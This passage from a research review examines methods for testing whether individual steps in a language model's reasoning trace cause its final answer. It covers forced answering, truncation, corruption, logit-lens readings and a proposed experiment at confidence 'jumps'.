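Li and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring steps from 50 correct traces, hid the line that stated the answer, and had the model answer from the rest. Accuracy generally stayed higher than when they chose the steps to delete by attention or by how uncertain the model was while writing them. Training the model to forget a high-scoring step also did not reduce accuracy on 25 unrelated problems more than training it to forget a low-scoring one. This makes general damage an unlikely explanation, but the training may still have weakened a skill that the same problem needs elsewhere, such as factoring.

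The method still relies on a forced answer, but its score measures how much the model's answer *before* step n depends on being able to produce that step, whereas a jump measures what the model gains from reading it. A plan that leaves forced-answer accuracy unchanged can therefore score highly, which is one of the method's aims. The score is hardest to interpret early in a difficult problem. In the constructed example, the forced answer just before step 2 is wrong 95% of the time, so the credit for choosing the right method would usually reflect a change in confidence in a wrong answer. The score also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the step supported that answer or counted against it.

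### What each method changes and estimates

The table lists these methods with forced answering and resampling for comparison.

| Method | What changes | What stays fixed | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answering | Whether the prefix includes the step | Earlier text; no later reasoning | Effect of adding the step if the model must then stop |
| Resampling | The step, for one the model writes instead | Earlier text | Total effect on the answer |
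| Added mistakes and other edits, then continuation | The step's content or wording | Earlier text | Total effect of the edit |
| Corrupting or deleting part of a finished trace | One part of the text | All other text | Direct effect; for deletion, necessity given the rest |
| Presenting one sentence alone | All other reasoning, which is removed | The sentence | Sufficiency of the sentence |
| Attention suppression | Access to one sentence | All text | Direct effect on later tokens |
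| Patching, then continuation (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane) | Activations of a stated step | Text up to that step | Total effect through one layer |
| Patching with supplied text (Kudo and colleagues) | Activations of one equation | All text before the answer | Direct effect on the answer |
| Steering | Activations at every token the model writes | The prompt | Total effect of one direction |
| Interventional step credit | The model's weights | Text before the step; the forced answer | Dependence of that answer on the ability to write the step |

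## Direct tests of the step at the jump

Scalena and colleagues make the best case that the step at a jump affects the answer. They forced an answer after every sentence of a trace and found that the model's confidence usually rose in one large step, which they call the commitment boundary. They describe the steps after it as epiphenomenal, meaning that they accompany the process without affecting it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* treats similar jumps only as evidence about timing. A decisive test would have to replace the step at the jump while leaving the earlier text unchanged, and neither study did this.

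### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues cut traces instead of editing them because the effect of an edit depends on how the model interprets the altered text, and because a model may work out the answer silently whatever the text says. Cutting avoids the first problem, since the model wrote everything that remains in the prefix. But the model can still calculate silently while giving a forced answer.

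They define the boundary as the step with the largest one-step rise in confidence:

i* = the step i for which pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁ is largest

Here pᵢ is the probability of the answer's most likely first token when the model is forced to answer after step i. The tests covered GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-26B on MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and a set of logic puzzles.

Even a curve that climbs at a nearly constant rate has a largest rise, so the definition doesn't guarantee a sudden commitment. The evidence for suddenness comes from 3,119 traces by GPT-OSS 20B, in which the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. But a sudden rise can occur at a step with no influence on the outcome. In the constructed six-step example, the largest rise in F is 16 times the next largest (0.80 against 0.05), and it comes at step 6, whose advantage is zero.

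The boundary's position varied mainly by model family. Gemma often reached it after 13% to 23% of its tokens, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43% to 68%. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its value with no reasoning and its value with the full trace.

The choice of traces makes this stability less surprising. They kept only traces in which reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5, so that probability was always at least 0.5 at the end. This rule drops traces in which the model found the correct answer and then abandoned it, which are the clearest cases of later text changing the outcome. It also drops traces in which the forced answer never changes, which made up about half of the multiple-choice examples in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*. Besides this confidence rule, they excluded traces whose answers share a first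 token, which removed about 9% of traces overall but 57% of Gemma's AIME traces.

Questions that a model can answer without reasoning can also produce a late jump. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 addition problems. The model got 98% right with no reasoning, 17% when forced to answer two-thirds of the way through its own trace, and 95% after the complete reasoning. Accuracy rises steeply somewhere in the last third, but the steps there can't be what first made the answer available. The paper suggests that an unfinished calculation makes the model more likely to give a partial result when forced to answer. The model could recover by finishing the sum, redoing it or checking it, and the forced answers can't distinguish between these. Scalena and colleagues' rule excludes such questions, so this problem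 doesn't affect their boundaries, but it may affect a forced-answer curve on unfiltered questions.

### Corrupting the text on either side

Scalena and colleagues then tested whether the text before the boundary matters more than the text after it. They took GPT-OSS 20B's traces on AIME 2025 and changed a share of the numbers by adding or subtracting between 1 and 5. In one condition, they kept only the text before the boundary and changed numbers in it. In the other, they kept the whole trace and changed only numbers after the boundary. They then forced an answer and checked whether it still matched the original.

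| Share of numbers changed | Prefix alone, corrupted | Whole trace, corrupted after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% of answers survive | 95% survive |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The prefix alone reproduced the original answer in every retained trace when no numbers were changed. This is good evidence that the prefix is enough to produce the answer, and the 95% figure suggests that the later text is largely redundant.

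The test is much weaker evidence about the boundary step. It corrupts numbers throughout the prefix, so an error in any earlier calculation could have changed the answer. In the constructed example, corrupting the numbers in steps 1 to 6 would often make the answer wrong, but this would not show the effect of step 6 in particular. To isolate that effect, an experimenter would have to corrupt only the boundary step, then separately corrupt only the rest of the prefix.

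The two conditions also differ in what else the model can read. When the later text is corrupted, the model still has an intact prefix that is enough by itself, but it has nothing else to read when the prefix is corrupted. A matched condition would corrupt the prefix and keep the later text intact. The experiments on answer position suggest that the model would then often copy the answer from the end of the trace, which could make the prefix look unimportant too.

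"Epiphenomenal" is also too strong a word for the later text, because the model does use it when it answers. With only the intact prefix, the model gave the original answer every time, but adding later text with half its numbers changed lowered the rate to 72%. The later text can override the prefix when the two disagree, though it has little effect when they agree.

Hindsight may partly explain the finding that later steps change nothing. Scalena and colleagues call a confident forced answer a "final guess" if it matches the answer after the full trace and a "mid-guess" if it doesn't, and they report that mid-guesses almost disappear after the boundary. If the forced answers along a trace are 12, 70, 70 and 33, then 70 is a mid-guess, but it would have been the final guess if the trace had ended one step earlier. Because the labels depend on the final answer, no mid-guess can come after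 the last change of answer. The labels don't guarantee the whole result, since the boundary is the largest rise in confidence, which need not be the last change of answer.

A fairer test chooses the stopping point without knowing how the trace ends. In Scalena and colleagues' early-exit experiment, a probe on GPT-OSS 20B's activations predicted whether the current guess was final. On MATH-500, stopping at the first such prediction cut token use by 39% and kept 89% of the accuracy of full traces. Waiting for five such predictions in a row cut token use by 26% and kept 98% of the accuracy. The model therefore reached most of its accuracy without the later text. The remaining losses could come from stopping before the boundary or from cutting later steps that would have corrected the answer.

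Scalena and colleagues similarly limit their conclusions to the answer a model would give if forced at a given step. They write that the suffix may push the model to commit when it would have gone on deliberating. They also warn against treating the later steps as useless, since these might calibrate the model's confidence or help it in a later exchange.

Earlier in the year, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, had used a similar jump as a reference point rather than a cause. They tracked the probability of the correct answer in truncated traces and compared its average over the four steps before each point with its average over the four steps after. They placed the "probability jump" where the difference was largest and sorted every "wait" by whether it came before or after the jump. In a model trained on about 800,000 examples, an early "wait" was about four times as likely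 to precede a rise of over 80 percentage points as in a model trained on about 1,000. Hwang and colleagues call these results correlational and say that only interventions on individual "wait"s could show their effects.

### Reading the answer with the logit lens

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* uses the logit lens to find its jumps without stopping the model. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, then converts the last layer's activations into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers' activations, which gives a rough picture of the developing prediction. The researchers used it to measure the probability of the correct answer's token at the end of each reasoning step.

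This avoids the effects of a suffix, but it has its own bias. The conversion is built to predict the next token, so the reading may rise when the model is about to write the answer, whether or not it worked the answer out earlier. In one MATH-500 example from the paper, the model proved in step 2 that an expression is at least (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = 16, and the lens gave the answer a probability of 0. In step 3 the model wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16", and the probability was 1. The jump fell on the sentence that states the answer, although the previous sentence already contained the derivation and the number.

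Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the researchers counted the model as committed when the probability exceeded 0.3, and compared this with whether the text had stated the answer yet. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches they recorded, the probability changed by less than 0.02 from one step to the next. The researchers call these "confabulated steps". They report that in 314 traces the committed answer never changed during such steps, and take this as a sign that the model wasn't really checking anything. But steps qualify only if the probability hardly changes, so the definition makes this result very likely.

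To test whether models use what the lens reads, the researchers removed the answer token's direction from the activations. In the most affected case, this changed whether the answer was correct on 11 of 20 questions. But removing that direction also makes the answer harder to write. In one example, the model began coherently and then repeated fragments of the answer word. The test therefore shows that the direction matters for producing the answer, but it provides little evidence about the reasoning that led there.

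### Cutting just before and just after a jump

The paper's main causal test is a paired truncation. The researchers cut a trace at a chosen step and had the model answer, then repeated this with a cut one or two steps away and a cut at a random step. All three cuts came from the same trace, so the difficulty of the question can't explain differences between them. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the model answered correctly after the chosen cut than after the other cuts.

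| Chosen cut | Traces | Compared with a nearby cut | Compared with a random cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "confabulated" step, where the probability is flat | 2,088 | +2.8 | +7.8 |
| A jump in probability that the text doesn't reflect | 410 | +4.6 | +16.1 |

The researchers expected cuts at jumps to lower accuracy because they thought a jump was hidden computation that the answer depends on. They interpret the flat-step result as evidence that these steps are empty continuation. But in each trace, they chose the flat step where the lens gave the correct answer the highest probability. If the lens and forced answers both track availability, forced answers should be more accurate at that step whether or not the model needed the text. The result also varied by task, from +10.3 points against a nearby cut on ProsQA, a planning task with only 39 traces, to −4.5 on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems.

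An appendix compares cuts on the two sides of a jump in 73 traces where both cuts were possible. Cutting before the jump gave two fewer correct answers than a nearby cut (−2.7 points), and cutting after it gave ten more (+13.7 points). If the jump had no effect, this 16.4-point difference would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

After these cuts, the researchers added a suffix asking for the answer and decoded greedily, rather than having the model resume its trace. The test therefore compares forced answers, F, and does not measure the continuation value, V. The paper gives no limit on reply length, so some replies may have included a little reasoning.

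According to the paper, the text before the jump was already enough for the model to derive the answer again, and the cut after the jump only removed redundant text from the end. The numbers support this only weakly, because a cut can be about as good as its neighbors even if all of them often give wrong answers, and the paper doesn't report how accurate the 73 answers were. With so few traces, the true difference before the jump could plausibly be anywhere from about −13 to +8 points.

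A simpler explanation is that forced-answer accuracy rises at the jump. Because some nearby cuts fall on the other side of the jump, a cut just before it would do slightly worse than its neighbors, and a cut just after it would do better. If so, the lens and forced answers give the same estimate of when the answer becomes available. This fits the paper's description of its framework as a measure of timing rather than of a step's causal importance.

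### Replacing a step with text from another trace

The researchers also tested flat steps by donor corruption, which replaces a step's text with text of the same length from another question's trace. They kept the rest of the trace and asked for a short answer. Across 1,733 traces, accuracy fell by 0.2 points when they replaced a flat step, 2.0 points when they replaced a nearby step and 2.1 points when they replaced a random one.

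This test is a useful addition to the truncation test because it changes only one step. It supports the claim that the final answer seldom depends directly on the wording of a flat step. The paper goes further and concludes that the model actively ignores these steps, but the average hides opposite effects on two benchmarks. Replacing flat steps lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA and raised it by 9.7 points on an object-tracking task, so the model must have used the text in some of these traces.

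All the average effects were small, including those of random steps. The rest of the trace usually still contained the results the model needed, and often the answer, so replacing almost any one step would have little effect. The researchers also didn't apply the method to the steps at jumps.

### An experiment to separate the readings

An experiment on the step at the jump should apply forced answers, free continuations and replacement to the same traces.

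1. Sample traces without selecting them by outcome, and force answers at every step with at least two suffixes. Use half of the answers to find the largest jump and the other half to measure it, because the largest of many noisy differences usually overstates the true one.
2. Force answers from the prefixes just before and just after the jump step, and sample free continuations from both. This gives F and V on each side.
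3. Replace the jump step with a sentence that lacks its content, such as a restatement of the question. Delete everything after it, then force answers and sample free continuations again.
4. Repeat step 3 with a paraphrase of the jump step, to measure the effect of editing as such.
5. Do the same at a randomly chosen step of each trace, for comparison.

Three readings of the jump predict different results.

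| Reading | Forced answers | Free continuations | After the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The step decided the answer | Rise at the step | Rise by a similar amount | Both give the answer less often |
| The step completed work that earlier steps had settled | Rise at the step | High before and after it | Forced answers fall; free continuations still reach the answer |
| The earlier text already made the answer available | High before the step, given a good suffix | High before and after it | Both still give the answer |

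Step 6 of the constructed example completes work that was already settled, so replacing it would return F to about 0.20 and leave V at 1.00. In the earlier example, where a model can't choose between two options and writes "I'll go with B", that step makes the choice, so replacing it would return both F and V for B to about 0.5. Real traces may fall between these two cases, so the experimenter should report the rise in V as a share of the rise in F. A share near 1 would support the causal reading of jumps, and a share near 0 would count against it.

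The free continuations from just after the jump would also test the claim that later steps are epiphenomenal. If it is right, almost all the continuations should end in the answer the model gives when forced to answer at that point. If a tenth end in another answer, further reasoning can still change the answer, even when the forced-answer curve of the original trace is flat after the jump.

A second replacement, which swaps the right number for a wrong one, would show whether the model relies on the step after writing it. A step can be predetermined and still be necessary, like a line of a long multiplication. In that case, V would be flat at the jump, but free continuations from the wrong version would often end in a wrong answer.

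Replacing one step can still leave its information in the trace if another step also contains it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* found this when it blocked attention to parts of a written addition and let the model continue. Hiding the sentence that used a carried digit did little more damage than hiding a random sentence. When the experimenters also hid the sentence before it, where the model had usually worked out the carry, the share of correct answers fell from 92.9% to 53.6%, compared with 78.6% when they hid a random pair. Hiding the linked pair also disrupted other digits, so the lost carry may not explain the whole drop. The proposed experiment should therefore also replace the jump step together with the earlier step that supplies its content, and compare the result with replacing a random pair.

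The experiment would take a moderate amount of compute. Detecting a 10-point change in V within a single trace takes about 400 free continuations per condition, so the four conditions (before the jump, after it, and after each of the two single-step replacements) need about 1,600. For a trace of the average length in Bogdan and colleagues' study, with the jump near the middle, that is about 3.4 million tokens, or a ninth of what resampling every sentence would take. The paraphrases, comparison steps and paired replacements would add to this, but the experimenter could use fewer continuations per trace and average over many traces.
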